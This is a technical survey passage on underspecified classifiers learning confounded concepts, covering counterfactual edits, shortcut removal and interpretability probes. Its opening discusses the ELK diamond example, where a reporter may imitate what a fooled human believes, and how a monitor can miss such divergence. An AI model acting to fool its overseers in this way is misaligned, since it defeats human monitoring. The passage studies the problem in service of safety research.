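Christiano and colleagues propose adding a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Besides the camera image, the reporter can use the planned actions and the internal computations of the model that predicts the image. The reporter's inputs may therefore differ between a real diamond and a fake even when the image is the same.

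People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. If they label every case correctly, two very different reporters would give identical answers in training. One translates what the predictive model has inferred into human terms. The other works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Their answers diverge when the system carries out a plan that would fool a person.

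These diverging inputs can arrive unnoticed. Friedl and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a model learns from an engineer's labels of code as correct or incorrect. "The code is correct" and "the engineer would call it correct" diverge on bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the same engineer monitors the model, the share *q* of diverging inputs that they recognize is zero. Finding no apparent divergence in a thousand pieces of code then sets no upper bound on the mix rate, even though the code contains the evidence.

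Better labels in training don't solve the problem. Friedl and colleagues prove that a method with no preference among equally capable systems may produce one that imitates the judgment of the person giving feedback, even if that person never makes a mistake in training. This can happen whenever there is some other distribution on which the person would be wrong. If the person makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under that feedback imitates the person's judgment, including those mistakes.

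### Candidates that nobody has named

A monitor that checks only named candidate concepts misses any concept left off the list. Someone who had thought only of "coin" and "right" would have had no reason to make the wall permeable, so they would not have found out that the critic assigned value to the wall.

One reply is that disagreement among trained classifiers can flag an input before anyone has described how their concepts differ. Armstrong and colleagues tried a version of this on CoinRun with an earlier form of ACE. The agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and saved the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to "go right" and "get the coin".

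A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each. After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. Another agent, which maximized the average of the two functions without any human choice, collected it in 65.42%. This agent could often satisfy both goals by picking up the coin on its way right. A classifier can't satisfy both concepts when given a picture of a duck in a forest, because it has to assign one label or withhold a decision.

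The candidates emerged only after the coins had moved. ACE can only strengthen disagreements that already exist, and until the stream contains inputs on which the intended concept and its rivals diverge, those disagreements can't reflect real differences between them. ACE would therefore have to run repeatedly on recent inputs, and it would detect a change some time after it happened.

The 2025 experiments by Daniels and colleagues don't measure this delay, because the unlabeled inputs were available together from the start.

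A group of ordinarily trained networks, like Goel, Pei and Wang's validators, could raise an alarm sooner, since training them doesn't require inputs on which the concepts diverge. But networks with the same bias may all learn the same wrong concept. The CoinRun agents moved right whatever random seed was used in training, so a group of them would probably all have run past the first moved coin, raising no alarm.

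Disagreement between classifiers can't expose a perfect fake image of the diamond either. If the classifiers receive only the image, their input is the same whether or not the diamond is there, so they will agree or disagree in the same way in both cases.

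## Edited and generated inputs that separate confounded features

If the deployment data has no picture of a duck in a forest, an observer can make one by taking a photograph of a mallard on a lake and replacing the lake with bamboo. The edited picture is a *counterfactual input*, which is edited or generated so that one feature changes while the others stay fixed. The observer then runs the classifier on both versions. If the prediction changes from "waterbird" to "landbird", the classifier used the background.

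### Why an edit can answer what a passive record cannot

In a stream that keeps the usual pairing of bird and background, the background never changes without the bird. An observer can intervene by editing only the background of a picture, so any change in the classifier's output must come from that edit. The stream's mix rate no longer matters, because the observer can choose to test the classifier only on inputs where the bird and background disagree. If the classifier exactly follows either the bird or the background, one edited picture reduces the observer's chance of error from 50% to zero.

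All four candidates need two edits, since each edit fills only one of the empty cells:

| Candidate | Waterbird moved from water to land | Landbird moved from land to water |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | Stays "waterbird" | Stays "landbird" |
| Background | Changes to "landbird" | Changes to "waterbird" |
| Both | Changes to "landbird" | Stays "landbird" |
| Either | Stays "waterbird" | Changes to "waterbird" |

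The test needs no correct labels, and it answers only question (b), not question (c).

Comparing an input with an edited copy of itself also avoids a problem with comparing groups, such as patients with and without a chest drain. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) points out that a gap between groups cannot confirm a shortcut, because the groups may differ in other ways. Its method adds or removes the suspected shortcut in an image and measures how much the prediction changes. For the collapsed-lung network, that would mean erasing the drain and leaving the lung as it was.

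*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) reports such a test on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The researchers masked the area around the eyes and had an image editor fill it in with glasses. The glasses raised the estimated age by about seven years on average.

### A model with one core feature and several shortcuts

Real classifiers may use several shortcuts at once. Alavi analyzes this case in a simple linear model. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one *core* feature, which determines the label people want, and *k* shortcuts. In training, the core matches the label with probability *p*, and shortcut *j* matches it with probability *ρⱼ*. The features are independent given the label.

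With unlimited data, a logistic regression learns to add up the evidence from each feature. A feature that matches the label with probability *u* adds or subtracts

*λ*(*u*) = ln( *u* / (1 − *u*) ),

which Alavi calls its *salience*. The total is the classifier's *logit*, a score whose sign gives the label and whose size reflects confidence.

Suppose the core feature is the bird, with reliability *p* = 0.99, and the shortcuts are the background (0.95) and a photographer's watermark (0.80). Their saliences are 4.60, 2.94 and 1.39. Even when both shortcuts point to the wrong label, the bird's salience exceeds their combined salience by about 0.26. The classifier's labels therefore always follow the bird, and an observer who saw only the labels would correctly conclude that it computes "bird". Its scores still depend on the background and the watermark, and if the bird were slightly less reliable,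 the two shortcuts would change the label when both were wrong.

Perfect confounding is a separate case because *λ*(1) is infinite. Training by gradient descent then converges to the linear rule with the widest margin between the two classes. If the core feature has size *a* and shortcut *j* has size *bⱼ*, they contribute to the score in proportion to *a*² and *bⱼ*². With a single shortcut, the classifier therefore follows whichever feature is numerically larger, although both predict the training labels perfectly.

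### Ranking edits by how far they move the score

An edit *randomizes* a shortcut if it replaces the shortcut's value with a coin flip and leaves everything else alone. Half the time the value stays the same, and the other half the shortcut's contribution reverses sign, which moves the score by twice the shortcut's salience. The average movement therefore equals the salience, so ranking edits by average movement ranks the shortcuts by how much the classifier relies on them. In the example, randomizing the background moves the score by 2.94 on average, and randomizing the watermark moves it by 1.39.

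Counting changed labels is less sensitive than measuring changes in the score. In a perfectly confounded case where the core feature contributes 1 to the score and two shortcuts contribute 0.8 each, an ordinary input scores 2.6. Reversing either shortcut lowers the score to 1, which leaves the label unchanged, while reversing both lowers it to −0.6, which changes the label. An observer who reversed one feature at a time and checked only the labels would therefore miss both shortcuts.

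The same thing happened when Alavi trained a deep network to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. Each photograph had eight added marks, and each mark matched the label 95% of the time. Randomizing any one mark changed at most 1.3% of the network's labels. A test based on changed labels found none of the marks in three of five runs, while the score-based test found all eight in every run.

Any edit moves the score a little, so the observer also needs a baseline. Alavi began with small changes that should be irrelevant, such as a slight blur or a change in brightness. These were too weak a baseline because some tests used pictures chosen for the network's extreme confidence about them, and almost any large edit to such a picture lowers the score.

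The better baseline is a placebo, which performs the same operation without changing the feature's value. For a background swap, the placebo replaces one lake with another. On Waterbirds, changing the type of background in confidently classified pictures lowered the score by an average of 8.6 to 9.1 in three networks, and the placebo lowered it by 1.6 to 2.3. To check for false alarms, Alavi replaced the real edit with a second placebo. The original baseline wrongly confirmed 14 of 64 such edits, and the placebo baseline confirmed none. Both confirmed all 34 real edits in the first round. Alavi had not planned this comparison and added the placebo after seeing the main results.

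Swapping the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test pictures changed 13.1% of a standard network's labels. Each new background was land or water at random, so only about half of the swaps should have changed the background type, and a network that followed the background perfectly would have changed about 50% of its labels. The 13.1% fits the earlier finding that such networks follow neither concept consistently.

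### Covering some shortcuts and not others

Alavi's method, PEEL ("Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn"), also uses the edits to repair the classifier. It retrains the network on edited pictures in which the detected shortcuts take random values. Such a shortcut is *covered* and no longer predicts the label, so its weight in the linear model falls to zero. PEEL then tests the new network and repeats the process until no edit changes the score more than the baseline does.

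The classifier is right on every combination of features if the salience of the core feature exceeds the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts. Covering one more shortcut therefore never lowers worst-group accuracy in the model, but it can lower accuracy on particular groups. For example, if a picture has a misleading watermark but the usual background, covering the background removes a cue that helps outweigh the watermark.

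Alavi tested this on bird pictures that had both a background shortcut and a watermark shortcut. Each row shows which shortcuts the retraining covered:

| Covered | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Both mislead (worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

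Covering either shortcut alone raised worst-case accuracy by about 20 points or more but lowered accuracy on pictures where the other shortcut was misleading. Earlier researchers had named this the Whac-a-Mole effect. The effect was much larger with the eight marks on cats and dogs. After retraining covered four of the marks, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on pictures where only the other four could mislead the classifier.

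A diagnosis is therefore no longer valid once the network changes. A network that has stopped using the background may rely more visibly on the watermark, and retesting only the background won't reveal this. In one of Alavi's runs on the watermarked birds, the procedure detected the watermark only in the second round, after it had dealt with the background.

In simulations of the linear model, the theory correctly predicted which groups the classifier would get wrong in all but 0.39% of 7,680 cases, and ranking by score put the shortcuts in the right order in 94% to 98% of instances. These results depended on editing every training input. When only half were edited, covered shortcuts kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

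### How many bad edits training can tolerate

An editor that should replace only the lake may also turn the mallard into a sparrow. If the picture keeps the label "waterbird", it teaches the network to ignore the bird. A *validator*, usually another AI model, checks each edit and rejects those that change the core. Let *δ* be the share of accepted edits that changed it anyway. In the linear model with balanced labels, every group stays correct as long as *δ* is below

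*δ*\* = ( *p* − *σ*(*R*_U) ) / ( 2*p* − 1 ).

Here *p* is again the probability that the core matches the label, and *U* is the set of uncovered shortcuts. *R*_U is their total salience, the sum of ln(*ρⱼ* / (1 − *ρⱼ*)) over *U*. The function *σ*(*R*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*R*)) turns this total back into a probability.

The formula follows in three steps:

1. Bad edits reverse the core in a share *δ* of the training inputs, so its reliability falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *δ*) + (1 − *p*)*δ*, which equals *p* − *δ*(2*p* − 1).
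2. The core still outweighs the uncovered shortcuts if this reduced reliability is greater than *σ*(*R*_U).
3. Solving *p* − *δ*(2*p* − 1) > *σ*(*R*_U) for *δ* gives the limit.

For *p* = 0.99, the tolerance depends strongly on coverage:

| Uncovered shortcuts | *σ*(*R*_U) | Tolerance *δ*\* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| Background (0.95) | 0.95 | 4.1% |
| Background (0.95) and watermark (0.80) | 0.987 | 0.3% |

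So an editor that damages one bird in fifty would be safe if the background were the only uncovered shortcut, but not if the watermark were uncovered too.

With perfectly confounded data, a single bad edit can ruin the classifier. Suppose retraining covers the watermark but not the background, and one edit turns a mallard on a lake into a sparrow on a lake while keeping the label "waterbird". This is the only training picture in which the bird and background don't match, and its label matches the background. A classifier that fits every example must classify that picture by its background. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, one such edit drove worst-group accuracy to zero as soon as training had fitted it, after 873 steps. Penalizing large weights prevented this, and so would one genuine picture whose background points to the wrong label.

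In the simulations, the failure point was within 0.01 of *δ*\*. Deep networks followed the formula less closely. On the watermarked birds with only the background covered, 5% bad edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, although Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10%. That prediction assumed balanced labels, but one class made up only 21% of the pictures. A corrected formula gives 3%, which fits the results, but Alavi derived it after seeing them. On cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp threshold.

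Bad edits also distort the diagnosis of an existing network. A network that classifies perfectly by the bird will change its label whenever an edit meant to change only the background also turns a mallard into a sparrow. An observer who doesn't know the bird changed will wrongly conclude that the network relies on the background.

### Exact edits and generated edits

The results so far used exact edits. Alavi had outlines of the birds and a separate collection of landscapes, so a program could replace every background pixel without changing the bird. Most image collections have no such outlines, so Alavi also tried generative editors, which change a picture according to a written instruction. The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining. In UrbanCars, the background and a nearby object both predict the type of car.

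| Dataset | Standard network | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA, hair color | 44.8% | Not available | 42.8% |

An early editor that could redraw the whole picture altered the bird or car in at least 75% of its edits, and the validator still accepted many of them. On Waterbirds, 64% of the accepted edits had altered the bird. Restricting the editor to the area outside the object almost eliminated this damage, but many edits then did not follow the instruction. In the main tests, only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the true type of background. Some instructions did not require such a change, so the editor's real success rate was somewhat higher. No editor could reliably add or remove a watermark.

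A failed edit makes a network seem to rely on the background less than it does, which is the opposite of the error a damaging edit causes. If only a quarter of the swaps turn water into land, a network that classifies entirely by background will change its label on only a quarter of the pictures and will seem to mostly follow the bird. The observer should therefore confirm that each edit worked before counting the result.

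On CelebA, where gender was again the shortcut, the procedure discarded the direct edit of gender because the edit also appeared to change hair color or the person's identity in a third of the pictures. In a photograph of a face, no outline separates the features that indicate gender from the rest of the image.

### What a generator can know about confounded features

Exact edits rely on people's knowledge of where a bird ends and its background begins. A general-purpose image editor was trained on many other pictures, which probably include ducks on dry land. A generator trained only on the confounded bird pictures has neither source of information. If it reproduced its training distribution perfectly, it would never produce a duck in a forest. It can produce one only by departing from that distribution, and its inductive bias determines how it departs.

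In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) found that some generators can produce images that separate confounded features. They used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image. The features were perfectly confounded in the training images, but the models still produced some combinations absent from those images, such as hearts in new colors and faces of young girls.

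*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, by Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), later gave a fuller account. The researchers saved models at different points in training and counted how often each one produced unseen combinations of colored shapes. Models saved early in training did so often, but their images did not yet resemble the data. At a useful intermediate stage, which they call "originative", new combinations were less common but the images were realistic. With further training, the models reproduced the data almost perfectly and the new combinations largely disappeared. The originative stage came after about 20 passes through the data for the shapes, but after 800 to 1,000 for photographs of faces.

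To find that stage, the researchers used a classifier trained on every combination of features, which nobody would have in practice. As a substitute, they suggest tracking how much an ensemble of classifiers disagrees on the generated images and how accurate the ensemble remains.

They then used 3,000 generated images in place of unlabeled deployment data. They trained 100 networks to fit the confounded labels and disagree on the generated images, with five different disagreement losses, one of them adapted from DivDis. Without such a loss, every network followed the same shortcut. The table shows the largest share of networks that any loss moved to another feature:

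| Images | Shortcut | With generated images | With real unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes | Color | 11% | 16% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Ethnicity | 23% | 38% |
| Faces (CelebA) | Pale skin | 9% | 14% |

Generated images therefore had part of the effect of real ones, but most networks kept the shortcut with either kind. Some of the change may also have come from networks becoming worse classifiers rather than learning a better concept. In the setting where 11% of the networks moved away from color, average accuracy on ordinary shapes fell from 100% to about 78%.

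Later work suggests that perfect confounding is an especially hard case for generators. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that accuracy on combinations missing from training declined as more were withheld, and that additional data helped little. It notes that earlier successes had dense coverage of the possible combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reported that the number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the number of images. The confounded bird data contain only two combinations, the fewest that can include both kinds of bird and both backgrounds. These findings need not contradict those of Scimeca and colleagues, who needed only some unseen combinations to appear and did not have to generate a particular one on request.

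Researchers can supply the missing knowledge as an assumption. According to *CoInD* (2025), standard diffusion models learn false dependencies between attributes even when every combination is equally common in training, and the problem is worse when some combinations are missing. *CoInD* adds a term to the training loss that penalizes these dependencies. But someone first has to decide which attributes should be independent, and for birds and backgrounds that decision already contains most of what the observer wanted to learn from the generator. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) similarly observes that methods in the field rely on strong assumptions, such as that effects add up in some hidden space.

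An image editor that has learned a correlation can fail in two ways. One is to leave the image mostly unchanged. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) tried to add beards to women's faces, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. Its editor, which follows that dataset's correlations, mostly left the faces as they were. Its flip rate was 1.3%, compared with 74.8% for a baseline that forced the change. If a classifier's output didn't change on these faces, an observer might take that as evidence that the classifier ignores beards.

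The other failure is to change both features together. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) points out that some fast editing methods also change gender when instructed to change hair color, and *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes the same tendency more generally. In the bird data, an editor that replaced a duck with a sparrow and also replaced the lake with bamboo would produce an ordinary picture. All four candidates would change their label to "landbird", so the edit would not reveal which one the classifier computes.

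### What edits leave open

Edits can test only features that have already been proposed. Alavi tried to automate the proposals by having AI models compare pictures that were difficult for a network with pictures it classified confidently. Without labels, the procedure picked the difficult pictures by low confidence and disagreement between two networks, and it confirmed the same edits as the labeled version in all nine runs with exact edits. But the pool already contained diverging inputs. On Waterbirds, 79% of the difficult pictures for the landbird class had water in the background, compared with none of the confident ones. A stream that keeps the usual pairing of bird and background would not contain this contrast.

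The procedure also missed a well-known shortcut in text. Networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another often rely on how many words the two share. None of Alavi's runs produced shared words as a candidate feature, because the method compared words and style but did not represent the relation between the sentences.

Alavi also trained a network to generate edits that would change a classifier's output. On cats and dogs, it learned to paint over most of the animal with stripes, and the validator accepted most of these pictures. With a perfect validator, the same approach found no significant edit on Waterbirds, even though swapping the background changes 13% of the labels.

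Running every intervention a test allows can still leave several explanations for a classifier's behavior. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo et al., 2026) proves that if two mechanisms respond identically to all of those interventions, the test must give both the same verdict. The theorem concerns tests of whether a language model's written reasoning produces its answer, but the proof applies to any test based only on responses. Suppose one network recognizes a waterbird by its whole body and another by its bill. Swapping backgrounds keeps the body and bill together, so both networks respond the same way no matter how many swaps are tried. To tell them apart, the observer would need a different edit, such as putting a duck's bill on a sparrow, or other evidence, such as interventions on the network's internal activations.

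An edited picture may also differ from real ones in unintended ways. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), which trains classifiers on pairs of original and edited images, notes that generating the second image shifts its distribution, so the pair differs by more than the chosen feature. A placebo made with the same editor can show how much of the response comes from the editing itself, if both edits have the same side effects. They may not if a duck looks less natural pasted into a forest than onto another lake.

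The label a classifier gives to a picture of a duck pasted into a forest is part of the rule it computes. But a network that labels pasted pictures by the background might label a real photograph by the bird, because the light on the feathers matches the trees. Edited pictures predict the network's behavior in use only to the extent that it treats them like real ones, and checking that requires some real photographs in which the bird and the background imply different labels.

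## What the model's internals can add

Two classifiers can give the same label to every recorded input and still compute those labels differently. An observer who has a classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can look for such differences directly instead of waiting for an input that the two classifiers label differently.

### When the weights answer the question

Take the paired images in which every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with a truck, and put the digit on the left and the vehicle on the right. A linear classifier computes

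score = *w*_L · *x*_L + *w*_R · *x*_R,

where *x*_L and *x*_R are the pixels of the left and right halves, and compares the score with a cutoff. Suppose that one classifier has *w*_R = 0 and another has *w*_L = 0, and that both label every pair correctly. Their outputs will match for as long as the pairing holds. But if *w*_R = 0, no change to the right half can affect the score, so that classifier can't be using the vehicle. The weights answer question (b), which concept the classifier computes, even at a mix rate of zero. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which covered only labels.

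Training can leave some weights close to zero, though rarely at exactly zero. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) proved this for a network with one layer of units between input and output, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Their inputs have *d* coordinates, two of which predict the label perfectly. A single cutoff separates the two classes on the simpler coordinate. The harder one needs two cutoffs, because one class lies in the middle and the other at both ends. The remaining coordinates are noise. After training, the weights on the simpler coordinate exceed those on the harder one by a factor that grows roughly as √*d*, and the weights on the harder one have barely moved from their random starting values.

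Most image networks are convolutional. They apply the same small filters at every position, so the digit and the vehicle pass through identical first-layer weights, which makes the weights harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues tested four such networks by editing the inputs instead of reading the weights. Randomizing the vehicles left the networks' scores essentially unchanged, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

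### When both features occupy the same pixels

The color and the shape of a blue triangle are in the same pixels, so no block of weights belongs to either one. A case with two pixels shows what this does to the evidence. Let *u* and *v* be features with values of +1 or −1, and let the pixels be

*x*₁ = *u* + *v* and *x*₂ = *u* − *v*.

A classifier that computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ outputs 2*u*, and one that computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ outputs 2*v*. If *u* and *v* are always equal in training, *x*₂ is always zero and both classifiers return *x*₁.

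The weights still differ, (1, 1) against (1, −1), so an observer who knows how the pixels encode *u* and *v* can tell from them which concept each classifier learned. But the observer can't learn that encoding from the training images, because the second pixel is blank in all of them. With only those images, the observer could see that the classifiers treat the second pixel differently, but not that one uses color and the other shape.

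A real network combines pixels through many layers, so observers usually study its *activations*, the values its internal units take on a given input, and look for patterns that correspond to concepts.

### Represented, used and correctly named

Suppose someone reports finding "the background feature" in a bird classifier. They could mean that the network *represents* the background, so its activations reveal which background a picture has, or that the feature *affects the output*, so changing it would change the score. The report also implies that the *name is correct*, meaning that the feature tracks the background and not something that usually accompanies it, such as the bird.

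A network can represent a feature without using it. One pretrained on general photographs may distinguish lakes from forests whether or not its final layer uses the difference. But if all the information must pass through a layer whose activations carry no trace of the vehicle, the output can't depend on the vehicle. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes networks trained on ten digits perfectly matched with ten kinds of object. Its results suggest that a network can effectively forget the harder features when the simple ones are enough to fit the training set.

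Three common methods provide evidence for different claims:

| Method | What the observer does | Claim it can support | What it needs besides unlabeled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trains a linear classifier to predict a concept from activations | The network represents something that predicts the concept | Labels for the concept |
| Attribution map | Scores each pixel by its estimated contribution to the output | The output is sensitive to those pixels, if the method is reliable | Access to the network, and comparison networks to check the method |
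| Activation intervention | Changes some activations and runs the rest of the network | Those activations affect the output | Access to the network, and a choice of what to change and what to replace it with |

None of them establishes the name by itself.

### Probes inherit the confounding

A linear probe is a direction **v** and an offset *b*, fitted so that **v** · **z** + *b* is positive when an image contains the concept and negative when it does not. Here **z** is the list of activations at one layer.

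Suppose an observer trains one probe for "waterbird" and another for "water background" on the fully confounded bird pictures. The same pictures are positive examples for both, so the two probes receive identical activations and labels. The same training procedure will then return the same direction for both, and nothing about that direction shows whether it represents the bird or the background. A probe is itself a classifier trained on confounded examples, so determining which concept it learned is the original problem again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces this weakness of probes to the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

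Imperfect confounding can mislead probes too. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (*Probing the Probes*, 2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, on the activations of a standard image network. They trained each probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. Because the activations had so many dimensions, every probe could separate its training pictures perfectly, so a perfect fit was no evidence of a good probe.

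The researchers then built probes that had never seen the object they were supposed to detect:

1. Train an ordinary probe for, say, "horse".
2. Collect 50 pictures without a horse that this probe wrongly labels "horse".
3. Train a second probe to separate those pictures from other pictures without a horse.
4. Test both probes on real horse pictures.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the probes trained only on false positives averaged 74% (guessing would give 50%). Their directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from scenery and other things that accompany the object.

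When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the pasted pictures look unnatural. Probes trained to match outlines of the object fell only from 63% to 59%. However, somebody has to draw those outlines, and these probes were less accurate on the original pictures.

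A probe can support the name "background" if its examples include ducks in forests and sparrows on lakes, with labels for the background. But an observer with those pictures can run the classifier on them instead. Probes and similar tools are more useful when the concepts can be told apart only on inputs where the classifier's labels would mean little, as in the biography experiment below.

### Attribution maps and what stands out in a picture

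An attribution map is meant to show which parts of an image the classifier used. A map that highlights a duck does not necessarily show that the network learned "bird", because the duck may also be the most conspicuous thing in the picture.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by training networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced condition, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The confounded networks clearly used the watermark as a cue. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both sets.

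The researchers then applied five popular attribution methods to test pictures with and without the watermark. The confounded networks did not stand out, though they should have if the maps showed what a network had learned. For networks from all three conditions, the maps assigned the watermarked area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. Across the confounded and balanced networks, the watermark's presence explained 61% to 70% of the variance in that area's importance, while the training condition explained only 2% to 3%. The area's importance was highest for the networks trained without watermarks.

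An edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use a trained network, produced similar maps. When Clark and colleagues reversed how the pictures stored brightness, so that larger numbers meant darker pixels, some methods assigned less importance to the watermark, although the pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well.

Some of the highlights may still have been right about the network's sensitivity. A balanced network may need to account for the watermark to detect the fur underneath it. The watermark's pixels would then affect the output without serving as evidence for "dog". Someone using the map to check whether the network had learned a shortcut would still draw the wrong conclusion.

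### Ranking features that move together

Many attribution methods can also rank features by their overall importance to a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a limit on such rankings when features are strongly correlated. They call a ranking *faithful* if it reflects the model, *stable* if it survives retraining, and *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order. No ranking can have all three properties:

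1. When two features are nearly interchangeable, some training runs produce a model that relies more on one, and other runs produce a model that relies more on the other.
2. A stable and complete ranking puts the two features in the same order for all of these models.
3. That order is wrong for some of them, so the ranking is not faithful.

In the fully symmetric case, retraining with a new random seed reverses the features' order half the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models brought the rate of reversals below 1%, but produced ties between interchangeable features.

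The result limits what an observer can learn from retrained copies of a classifier, but question (b) concerns one fixed classifier, so it doesn't require stability. For the linear digit-and-vehicle classifier with *w*_R = 0, the correct ranking is obvious. The average ranking from Caraker and colleagues would describe what the training procedure tends to produce, and the deployed classifier might be an exception.

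Features also need not be interchangeable just because they are perfectly confounded. Shah and colleagues' networks consistently chose the digit.

### Changing activations directly

An intervention tests whether part of a network affects its output. If *m*(*x*) is the score on input *x*, and *a* is the value of some internal unit, the effect of changing *a* to *a*′ is

effect = *m*(*x*, with *a* set to *a*′) − *m*(*x*).

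Suppose a network for the paired images has a unit *D* that responds to the digit and a unit *V* that responds to the vehicle, and its score depends only on *D*. The observer gives the network a 0 with a car and replaces the value of *V* with the value it takes for a 1 with a truck. The score doesn't change, but it does if the observer replaces the value of *D* instead. Each replacement produces an internal state that combines a digit and a vehicle that never occur together in the data, and so creates a counterpart of the missing diverging input inside the network.

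This answers question (b) only if the observer knows which unit is which. If the digit and the vehicle match in every available image, *D* and *V* may respond identically to all of them. The intervention then shows that one unit matters and the other doesn't, but the observer can't tell from the units' responses which one represents the digit. For side-by-side images, the observer can find out by tracing the connections back to the pixels. For color and shape, the observer needs an image in which the two disagree, or some other knowledge of how the network encodes them.

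Even after a feature has been named, researchers still need to intervene on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses descriptions that AI systems write for internal features after looking at the inputs that activate them. A good description distinguishes those inputs from others but doesn't confirm that the feature affects the output, because an earlier layer could be driving both the feature and the output.

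The replacement value also matters, because zero is not always neutral. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes the same problem with inputs. Erasing the digit from a paired image leaves that half black, which may push a network toward predicting a 1, because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0. Setting an activation to zero could have a similar effect.

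Another difficulty is that a network may normally use two pathways when either is enough to produce the right label, so removing one may change nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes the effect of a fully specified intervention, which has one correct value, from the claim that the mechanism is in a particular component, which the same evidence may not settle.

A successful intervention can also be ambiguous. People can often change a language model's behavior by adding a *steering vector*, a fixed direction, to its activations. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* found that perpendicular changes to these vectors made almost no difference to their effect, so many different directions work about equally well. A vector's success is therefore weak evidence that it is the direction the model uses for the trait. According to the paper,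 extra assumptions or checks across several environments can make it possible to identify a unique direction.

### Several explanations for one network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to recover the algorithm a network runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria lead to a unique explanation. They used a small network that computes XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible input pairs, so they could list explanations exhaustively.

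One way to explain a network is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces its behavior by itself, and then interpret each piece of the circuit as a logical operation. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a single network, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in all. Another way is to start from a proposed algorithm and look for parts of the network that match its steps, which gave 159 perfect matches. The counts grew with network size.

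This ambiguity doesn't affect the answer to question (b) if all the explanations imply the same label for every possible input. With the XOR network, for example, we know which function it computes, and the only doubt is how. The ambiguity matters when the explanations fit only the inputs that the observer has tested. Suppose a network for the paired images has a digit pathway and a vehicle pathway, and either one alone reproduces every label on confounded pairs. One researcher could isolate a circuit with only the digit pathway and report that the network computes "digit", while another isolates one with only the vehicle pathway and reports "vehicle", both with perfect scores. For a 0 with a truck, the two circuits give different labels, and the whole network's label depends on how it combines the two pathways.

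### Learning from networks whose behavior is known

Patterns inside a network can sometimes predict which concept it learned, even when nobody can say exactly how it computes the labels. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses. One candidate rule, "equal count", accepts a string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other, "nested", also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. A string such as ")(" separates them, because it satisfies "equal count" but not "nested".

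Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. On 1,000 strings where the two candidate rules disagree, most networks fell into two clusters, one for each rule. A small third group accepted or rejected these strings based on their first symbol. These networks can't have used that shortcut on strings like those in training, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. They had learned a rule that matched neither candidate, and their outputs on the training-like strings did not reveal this.

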